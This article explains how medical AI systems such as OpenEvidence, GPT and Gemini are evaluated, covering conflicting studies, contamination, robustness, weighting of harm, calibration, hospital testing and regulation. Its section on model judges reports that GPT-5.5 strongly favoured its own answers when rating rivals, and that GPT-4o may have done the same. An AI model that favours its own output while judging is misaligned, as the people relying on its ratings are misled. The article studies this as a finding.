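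The source-quality result is odd, because these physicians couldn't see the citations. They could judge the sources only from the answer's text, which sometimes named a guideline. Another third of the physicians did see the citations, and in that group OpenEvidence's lead was larger on every quality. Its lead on accuracy was 35.7 points, even though the answers were the same. The citations may have helped physicians check the answers, or made the answers look more trustworthy. They may also have revealed which system wrote each answer.

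Length also mattered, as every system had a positive win difference on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which is probably part of why it came last. OpenEvidence led by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain why it came first.

Familiarity with OpenEvidence had a smaller effect. The product led on accuracy by 33.8 points among physicians with an account and by 22.6 points among those without one.

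Agreement between the physicians was again limited. Two physicians who judged the same pair of answers were within one step of each other on the five-point scale in 74% to 77% of cases. Choosing at random would give 52%, or more if most choices fell near the middle. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities. It was only 0.09 for verifiability, so the physicians evidently had different ideas of what makes an answer easy to verify.

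### Why did the two studies disagree?

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real questions | Users of a hospital's version of GPT | Users of OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Reviewers | 12 clinicians | 149 physicians |
| Specialty matching | None reported | Yes |
| Reviewers' task | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose between two answers |
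| Qualities that only this study judged | Safety, clarity | Clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
| How OpenEvidence received the questions | By hand, through its website | By program, through its API |
| Highest-rated system | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence |

Each set of real questions came from users of the type of tool that won. Physicians learn what a tool does well and send it suitable questions. Adam Rodman, a physician quoted in Spichak (2026), *Generalist Versus Specialist*, uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose but takes difficult cases to a general model. If many physicians do the same, questions from OpenEvidence will favour OpenEvidence, and questions from a hospital's GPT will favour general models. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Any advantage on the GPT questions would have to extend to general models as a group, since Gemini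 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on them.

The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, however, because the studies also disagree on HealthBench, whose questions came from neither group of users. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence again came first on every quality, leading by 14.1 points on accuracy. In the NYU study, which used model judges to apply a rubric, it scored at least 14 points below every general model on HealthBench. At least seven months also passed between the two tests, so the product may have changed.

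The qualities that reviewers judged explain some of the difference. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity in the NYU study. Feng and colleagues didn't ask about clarity, but they did ask about sources and ease of checking, where a product built around citations should do well. However, reviewers judged accuracy and completeness in both studies, and the results were still opposite.

Eric Oermann, the senior researcher on the NYU study, suggests another reason in Palmer (2026), *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*. He says the NYU clinicians tended to ask short questions, while the questions sent to OpenEvidence were far longer. The questions that Feng and colleagues print don't clearly show this difference. None of the 20 in their random sample is longer than about 30 words, and one is just "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

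How the researchers accessed the products may matter more. The NYU researchers had no access to OpenEvidence's API, the interface that lets programs send questions directly, so they typed each question into its website. A peer reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers across systems, but the researchers declined because layout and length affect how useful an answer is in practice. Feng and colleagues used the API and displayed every answer in the same format, which could have hidden the disorganised layout that NYU's reviewers disliked.

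### Objections and interests

OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the NYU study and apologise publicly. It complained, among other things, of contamination, meaning that general models may have learned the answers to MedQA and HealthBench in training. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, says the company chose not to train on them. The journal's reviewers had also raised the problem of contamination. It is a good reason to give those two tests little weight, even though OpenEvidence has since promoted its own perfect MedQA score, as Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. But contamination can't explain the result on the 100 NYU questions, which had never been public.

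The company objects that the researchers did not explain clearly how they chose those questions. Vishwanath and colleagues describe them as a sample of anonymous questions from the hospital's system. They published the scoring rubric and some examples, but not the full set, so outsiders can't check the selection. Wolters Kluwer likewise calls the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and says the study had no rigorous clinical standard to compare the answers with.

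OpenEvidence also alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest. It says that the researchers asked for API access to power a competing product at NYU, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stands by its results and disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and the university required. An interest in a rival product could affect a study's design, but it would not by itself explain why 12 blinded clinicians all ranked the systems in the same order.

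The second study has a more direct link to a vendor. According to Palmer, OpenEvidence approached Feng's group three days after the NYU paper came out, and the new results were public less than two weeks later. The company helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the participating physicians. None of the researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which.

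These precautions guard against bias in the analysis, but not in the choice of questions or reviewers. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the review. Those who did may well like the product more than most physicians do, although the result for physicians without an account suggests that this was not the main cause of the findings.

Feng and colleagues have released all their questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers can have new physicians review the same answers. That would show whether the results depend on the reviewers, but not whether they depend on the questions. A better test would mix questions from hospitals' general chat tools with questions from clinical products, have specialists review the answers, and keep every vendor out of the survey.

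### What the clinical tools add to a model

Neither study shows whether medical fine-tuning helps. OpenEvidence combines a language model with retrieval from medical literature. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and found no confirmed fabrications. They did not check whether the cited articles supported the answers.

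An answer from such a system depends on the search, the collection it searches, the underlying model, the model's instructions and the layout of the reply. The companies haven't published which models they use or how they trained them. The researchers in both studies also let the general models search the web, so each study compares one combination of model and search with another.

The broader explanations in both papers are therefore speculative. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that scale and general reasoning may matter more than medical tuning for some tasks, while Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's success to engineering for a particular group of users. To test these explanations, researchers would have to give a medical model and its base model the same search results and instructions, then ask blinded physicians to compare the answers.

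The results also say nothing about open-weight models, since neither study included one that a hospital could download.

### Can model judges replace the physicians?

Feng and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to three model judges: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The judges received the same pairs of answers without names and rated the same five qualities, with no rubric. The researchers then used Kendall's tau to compare each judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking.

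Tau compares two rankings of the four systems, which form six pairs. It is the number of pairs the rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On accuracy, the physicians' order was OpenEvidence, Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.5. Suppose a judge's order is OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini, Claude. The judge agrees with the physicians on the three pairs that include OpenEvidence and disagrees on the other three, so tau is 0 even though both put the same system first.

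The next table gives the average tau over the five qualities. The last column shows how many of the 30 pairs, six per quality, were in the physicians' order, as calculated from the average tau.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

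Guessing would order about 15 pairs correctly, so GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than chance. It strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians ranked those answers last on every quality. Combining the three judges didn't remove the problem and did worse than using either Gemini or Claude alone.

The figures somewhat understate how well the judges agreed with the physicians. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, with win differences of −1.5 and −2.1, but reversing those two counted against a judge as much as reversing two systems that were far apart. The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. They were less reliable about the order of the other systems, and they exaggerated the differences between systems.

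This matters for the HealthBench result in the NYU study, where the three judges were also among the systems tested. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, argues that model judges reward answers that resemble their own. GPT-5.5's ratings support that concern, but the judges generally preferred OpenEvidence, so they don't automatically favour general models over clinical tools. The NYU judges were also given physician-written criteria. In *LiveMedBench*, a rubric brought a judge's scores closer to physicians' scores, so the poor agreement found by Feng and colleagues may not apply to HealthBench.

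Kocaman and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank the answers by accuracy, relevance and conciseness, and its ratings differed considerably from the physicians'. They suspect that it recognised and favoured its own answers. But they also report that it preferred the small medical model, so self-preference can't have decided the result. The instructions to GPT-4o stressed conciseness, which John Snow Labs had trained its models for.

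## Do good scores mean a model is safe to rely on?

In September 2026, OpenEvidence reported a perfect MedQA score for Darwin, a new medical model. According to Healthtech Analytics' *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the test had 660 questions, about half the usual number. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, or about two, five and six mistakes respectively.

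MedQA is now saturated, meaning the best models all score so close to the maximum that the differences between them are almost useless to a buyer. None of Darwin's three leads would be statistically significant after a correction for three comparisons. Microsoft's researchers suspected in 2024 that some MedQA questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. If any of those are among the 660, Darwin got full marks partly by choosing the same wrong answers.

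A model that answers all 660 questions correctly could still plausibly get as many as 0.45% of such questions wrong, because a model with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.9955⁶⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports that US clinicians were sending OpenEvidence over 40 million queries a month. At that volume, an error rate of 0.45% would mean about 180,000 wrong answers a month. The real number could be very different, because clinicians don't ask exam questions and most of them can't use Darwin yet.

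Exam scores have long been a poor guide to other clinical work. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* cites earlier studies in which models that rivalled people on exams did less well in simulated clinical settings and when advising on real emergency-room patients. MedGemma-4B's exam gains also disappeared on MR-Bench, which uses hospital records.

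### Has the model already seen the questions?

Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, can raise a model's score without making it better at medicine. MedQA has been public since 2020, and people have copied its questions into other datasets and web pages that developers may use for training. Developers can find and delete exact copies in the training text, but reworded or translated questions are much harder to find.

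Researchers can look for contamination by giving a model part of a test question and seeing whether it can complete it. *Benchmark bickering* by Kucharski reports that OpenEvidence supported its contamination complaint against the NYU study with a demonstration of this general kind. Such a demonstration can show that a model has seen a question before, but not how much this raised its score, because a capable model would have answered many of the same questions correctly anyway.

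Private test questions give a better idea of the effect of contamination. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at an academic hospital, and published only some of the cases. To see what contamination would look like, they deliberately gave two models the public cases, putting the cases in Gemini 3.5 Flash's prompt and fine-tuning MedGemma 1.5 4B on them with LoRA. Both models then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main comparison showed this pattern, so large-scale memorisation seems unlikely there, although a small leak could go unnoticed.

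### New cases, with physicians for comparison

Researchers can also use recent cases, as in *LiveMedBench*. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,407 case reports that journals published in the first half of 2025 into 6,605 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The questions follow a patient over time. In one case, a 30-year-old woman has had knee pain for two years, and the model must first interpret an X-ray. Later questions cover the biopsy, chemotherapy and what to do once the tumour has spread to her lungs.

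A model passes a case only if it answers all the questions about it correctly. These are some of the results:

| Model | Type | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Closed, general | 35.7% |
| GPT-5 | Closed, general | 35.5% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | Open, general | 34.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed, general | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed, general | 25.6% |
| Lingshu-32B | Open, medical | 20.1% |
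| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Open, general | 17.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | Open, medical | 15.6% |

The strict pass rule explains much of the difference from MedQA scores. A case has 4.7 questions on average, so a model that got 80% of the questions right, with its errors spread at random, would pass about 0.8⁴·⁷ ≈ 35% of cases. The rule makes some clinical sense, since a good treatment for the wrong disease doesn't help the patient. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably do better.

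Wang and colleagues also gave 100 of the cases to 78 physicians, matched by specialty. Each case got three answers from attending physicians and three from more senior ones. The senior physicians scored highest. Only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 outscored the attending physicians, and with 100 cases their small lead could easily be chance. Because o3 also wrote the questions and screened them for errors, the questions may favor OpenAI's models.

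GPT-5 passed up to 45.0% of cases from before its training data ended, but its pass rate was nearly 10 points lower on later cases. In *LiveMedBench*, no model dropped more than 4 points. Memorised older cases and missing newer knowledge could both contribute to the drops in both studies. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital, because it will be asking about patients whose cases haven't been published yet.

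### Same patient, different description

Even a question that a model has never seen can contain accidental clues to the answer. Robustness tests check whether a model relies on such clues by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes such an audit of 16 models. It starts with ordinary MedQA questions and keeps only those that a model answers correctly. If the model then fails an altered version, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

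Wu and colleagues did something similar with cases from practice. Physicians made 1,000 variants of 100 cases by changing details without changing the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants. Four clinical tools that retrieve medical literature declined less than the general models, perhaps because the retrieved text keeps their advice closer to published recommendations.

Triage advice can also shift with irrelevant information. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a stress test of OpenAI's consumer health tool, which launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that the tool was susceptible to social anchoring, which means giving too much weight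 to other people's opinions of the patient's condition. This weakness could matter in ordinary use, because a patient with chest pain may well mention that a relative thinks it is only indigestion.

Some failed stress tests matter less than this. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, warns that they can be clinically unrealistic, for example by using data that don't resemble routine records. A model's failure on a bizarre alteration may never affect a patient. Wu and colleagues' variants are more convincing because physicians checked each change.

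### Knowing a guideline and using it

A model may state a guideline correctly and still fail to identify a patient it applies to. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Physicians in China wrote 1,536 questions with a rubric for each, and linked every medical claim in the rubrics to a passage in a published source, so anyone who disagrees with a score can look up the evidence behind it.

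The questions come in three kinds. Some ask what a guideline recommends, and others describe a patient and ask a specific question. The hardest ones give a real laboratory report with little context and don't name the problem.

Here is an invented example of the hardest kind. A 62-year-old man with a fatty liver has an AST of 58, an ALT of 49 and a platelet count of 165. None of these looks alarming, but a doctor can combine them in a score called FIB-4, which estimates the risk of scarring in the liver:

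> FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT) = (62 × 58) / (165 × 7) ≈ 3.1

Doctors commonly treat a result above 2.67 as a sign of likely advanced scarring, which calls for further tests. A model that can state this threshold will still miss the problem if it doesn't calculate the score.

On guideline recall, all ten models got between 311 and 318 of the 319 questions right. On the questions that described a patient, they earned between 29% and 66% of the available points, and on the laboratory reports between 18% and 45%. Zhao and colleagues also broke down the scores on the laboratory reports by what the answer had to do:

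| Task | Average | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the relevant findings | 77% | 58–88% |
| Do the calculation | 39% | 19–62% |
| State the rule that applies and name its source | 17% | 9–34% |
| Apply the rule to the patient | 37% | 21–70% |
| Recommend what to do | 16% | 8–25% |

The models usually found the abnormal results but often underestimated their significance. Some of the lowest scores reflect the format of the answers as well as the reasoning. Every model was better at applying rules than at stating them and citing their sources, so the models must sometimes have used a rule without citing it. Longer answers also earned more points in a separate check of two models.

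The two medical systems in the study came out ahead overall, but they were strongest on different questions. Baichuan-M4 led on the described patients, with 66% to OpenEvidence's 36%, while OpenEvidence led on the laboratory reports, with 45% to Baichuan-M4's 37%. The researchers used OpenEvidence through its website, under different conditions from the other models. They also caution against drawing conclusions about medical systems in general from two examples.

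### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two models decide which of 1,000 patients need emergency care, and 100 of them do. The last column shows a program that sends no one to emergency care.

| | Model A | Model B | Never an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Patients sent to emergency care unnecessarily | 90 | 40 | 0 |
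| Emergencies missed | 10 | 60 | 100 |

All three are 90% accurate. If a missed emergency does w times as much harm as an unnecessary visit, the total harm is 90 + 10w for model A and 40 + 60w for model B. The totals are equal when w is 1, so model A is safer whenever a missed emergency does more harm than an unnecessary visit. If it does 20 times as much harm, the totals are 290 for model A and 1,240 for model B.

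Real systems also differ in this way. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Jia and colleagues found that OpenEvidence, which is meant for clinicians, erred on the safe side in a similar test.

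Some benchmarks now include penalties for errors in the score. In Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, 20 models scored between −116.6 and 73.5 on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, but the test could not distinguish it from the next four models, which included GPT-6 Astra at 68.8. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score and did worse than escalating every patient would have. Small models like this are the easiest for hospitals to run themselves, so their safety needs particularly careful checking.

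Wu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the severity of errors. Each of their cases lists many actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic. Board-certified specialists rated how much good or harm each of the 4,249 actions would do. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action and an error of omission if it leaves out an important one.

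Across 20 language models and four clinical tools, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Taking no action could have caused severe harm in 37%, so even the worst system was safer. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a doctor who checks an answer only for false statements would miss most of them.

The clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, with no significant differences among the four. This agrees with the physicians who preferred OpenEvidence to general models, but not with the NYU study. Retrieval could explain the result here too. A prompt that encouraged complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse.

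Models also give unsafe answers to patients' own questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues judged as unsafe 5% to 13% of the answers that four models gave to 222 such questions. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, are now old.

### Confident errors and questions without an answer

*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* warns that models can make up plausible facts, citations or patient data. Models may state these as confidently as everything else, and an error does more damage when the reader doesn't know to doubt it.

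Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence or, if they have access, use the probability it assigns to its answer. Here are invented results for 1,000 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 (85%) |
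| 75% | 300 | 210 (70%) |
| 55% | 100 | 50 (50%) |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

> 0.6 × |0.85 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0.70 − 0.75| + 0.1 × |0.50 − 0.55| = 0.08

This model is overconfident by 8 points on average. It made 230 errors, 90 of them with 95% confidence. If a hospital had staff check only the less confident answers, they would miss those 90 errors. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model should measure overconfidence again afterwards, because fine-tuning on small datasets often makes models overconfident. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* aims to reduce this problem.

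Sometimes the only right response is that the question has no answer, because the record lacks the information or none of the options is correct. Ordinary exam scoring rewards guessing in this situation. With four options, a guess earns a quarter of a mark on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Suppose that a test instead gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −k for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if

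> p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

If the penalty k is 3, the model should answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. A developer who trains a model with this penalty rewards it for declining when unsure, which might reduce the invented answers about patients' records that Dorfner and colleagues reported.

A model can also decline too often, as UpToDate may have done in the NYU study. Test results should therefore show both how often a model declines and how often its answers are wrong.

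### What happens when doctors use the model?

OpenEvidence added a caveat to Darwin's results. Healthtech Analytics quotes the company as saying that these benchmarks test a model alone, while in practice clinicians use the model to aid their own judgment. The result then depends on what the clinicians ask and which suggestions they accept.

Wu and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 101 US generalist physicians. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the specialist-consultation cases, two under each of three conditions: with conventional resources but no AI, with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and with anything they liked, including AI. The order of the conditions varied between physicians. Because each physician served as their own comparison, differences in skill between physicians should not have affected the result much.

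The physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below the leading models working alone. With a prompt that encouraged complete answers, GPT-5.4 was the strongest model available to the researchers, but its own score would have been a poor predictor of how well physicians did with it.

The chat records help explain this. Physicians who used the chat averaged only 1.8 exchanges with GPT-5.4 and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. They also included appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had not suggested. If they had added its good suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have been better than both the physicians' plans and the model's.

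The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the physicians' losses. A busy doctor writes a short plan and may leave out a sensible step because it seems obvious or can wait, while a model can easily list everything. The study also measured written plans, not what happened to patients. Even so, a hospital can't assume that replacing one model with a higher-scoring one will improve care by the same amount. Making the important suggestions easier to notice might improve care more.

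Greater accuracy can also make people less careful. Wu and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. A doctor who has seen 200 good answers in a row is less likely to question the next one.

### Few trials, and mostly of old models

Trials like this are rare. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 PubMed records on generative language models in health care from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and 84 were randomised trials. Of the 835 records on medical question answering, nine had such a design.

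The studies also tend to examine old models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the time from the release of the newest model named in each study to the study's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. For randomised trials over the whole period, the median was 21 months. A hospital that wants to rely on trial evidence will therefore usually find results for a model it wouldn't choose today.

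Slow trials don't seem to be the main cause. Among studies of model families still in development, randomised trials lagged no further behind than other studies, although only 22 trials fell into this group. The larger difference was that 62% of the randomised trials that named a model had tested a discontinued family. This figure may be somewhat too high because the analysis treats "GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT" as one family, but ChatGPT is also a product that has run many newer models.

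Half of the randomised trials didn't specify which version of the model they tested. The researchers identified models from titles and abstracts, so some trials may give the version elsewhere. If a trial of a closed model never gives the version, nobody can repeat the trial or tell whether the result applies to the model now on sale.

Medical models such as Meditron and MedGemma made up only 1.6% of the models mentioned in these records, so there is very little trial evidence on whether medical training makes a model more useful or safer in practice.

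### What should a hospital check before use?

Published scores can't establish whether a model is safe for a particular hospital, so the hospital has to run its own test. The questions should come from the people who will use the model and should keep their abbreviations, spelling mistakes and omissions. Some should have no answer. The hospital should add extra cases of rare emergencies, because a random sample may contain none, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the overall error rate. Nobody should use the test questions in prompts or for fine-tuning.

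The size of the test determines which errors it can reveal. The table shows the probability that a model makes no severe errors in a test, given its true rate of severe errors.

| True rate of severe error | 50 cases | 100 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 86% | 74% | 41% |

A model that makes severe errors at about the lowest rate in the study by Wu and colleagues would have roughly a one-in-five chance of getting through 50 cases without a severe error. To be reasonably sure that a model's rate is below 1%, a hospital would need to test it on about 300 cases and find no severe errors in any of them.

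Clinicians from the relevant specialty should review the answers blind. For each error, they can record the probable harm (mild, moderate or severe) and whether it was a false statement or an omission. To catch omissions, they need to decide what a good answer must contain before they read the model's. They should also check the answer key. Cortico found that its benchmark's old labels disagreed with a reference standard on 37 of 142 cases, so a local key written by one clinician may well contain mistakes.

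Testing a product exactly as staff will use it is the safest approach. When Wu and colleagues typed some of their cases into clinical AI products by hand, every product that could be tested both ways scored lower than it had through its programming interface. The two sets of tests took place at slightly different times, so updates could explain part of the gap. But a product's website may also use different instructions or settings, and a hospital that tests only the programming interface wouldn't notice.

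After the test, the hospital should keep using the same version of the model and record its exact name, the prompt, the settings and any document collection the model searches. Changing any of these can change the answers. If the model is closed, the hospital should ask the maker for a fixed version and for notice before withdrawing it.

The hospital should repeat the same test after every update, because a better average can hide new dangers. Suppose an update corrects 20 mild errors and introduces five severe ones. The model now gets 15 more answers right, but the hospital may have good reason to reject the update. Reviewers should look at each answer that was right before and is now wrong. Because medical knowledge also changes, the hospital needs to replace outdated questions and rerun the test from time to time even when the model stays the same.

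Finally, users need a quick way to reach a person. Doctors might call a specialist, and patients might call a nurse or an emergency number. The hospital should decide in advance which questions go straight to that person, such as those about possible emergencies or high-risk drugs. It can use its own calibration results to add questions on which the model is unsure, but this will miss confident errors, so users must be able to ask for a person at any time. The hospital should also make bad answers easy to report, and it should include each serious error in the next test.

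### US and EU rules

How US and EU law treats software depends mainly on what the software is for and who uses it. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let professionals review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients or analyses medical images.

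In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment before sale. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties such as risk management and human oversight for AI in devices that need this assessment. Because the device rules depend on intended purpose, a general chat model may fall outside them even if a triage product built on it does not. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model for triage may therefore take on some of a manufacturer's duties.
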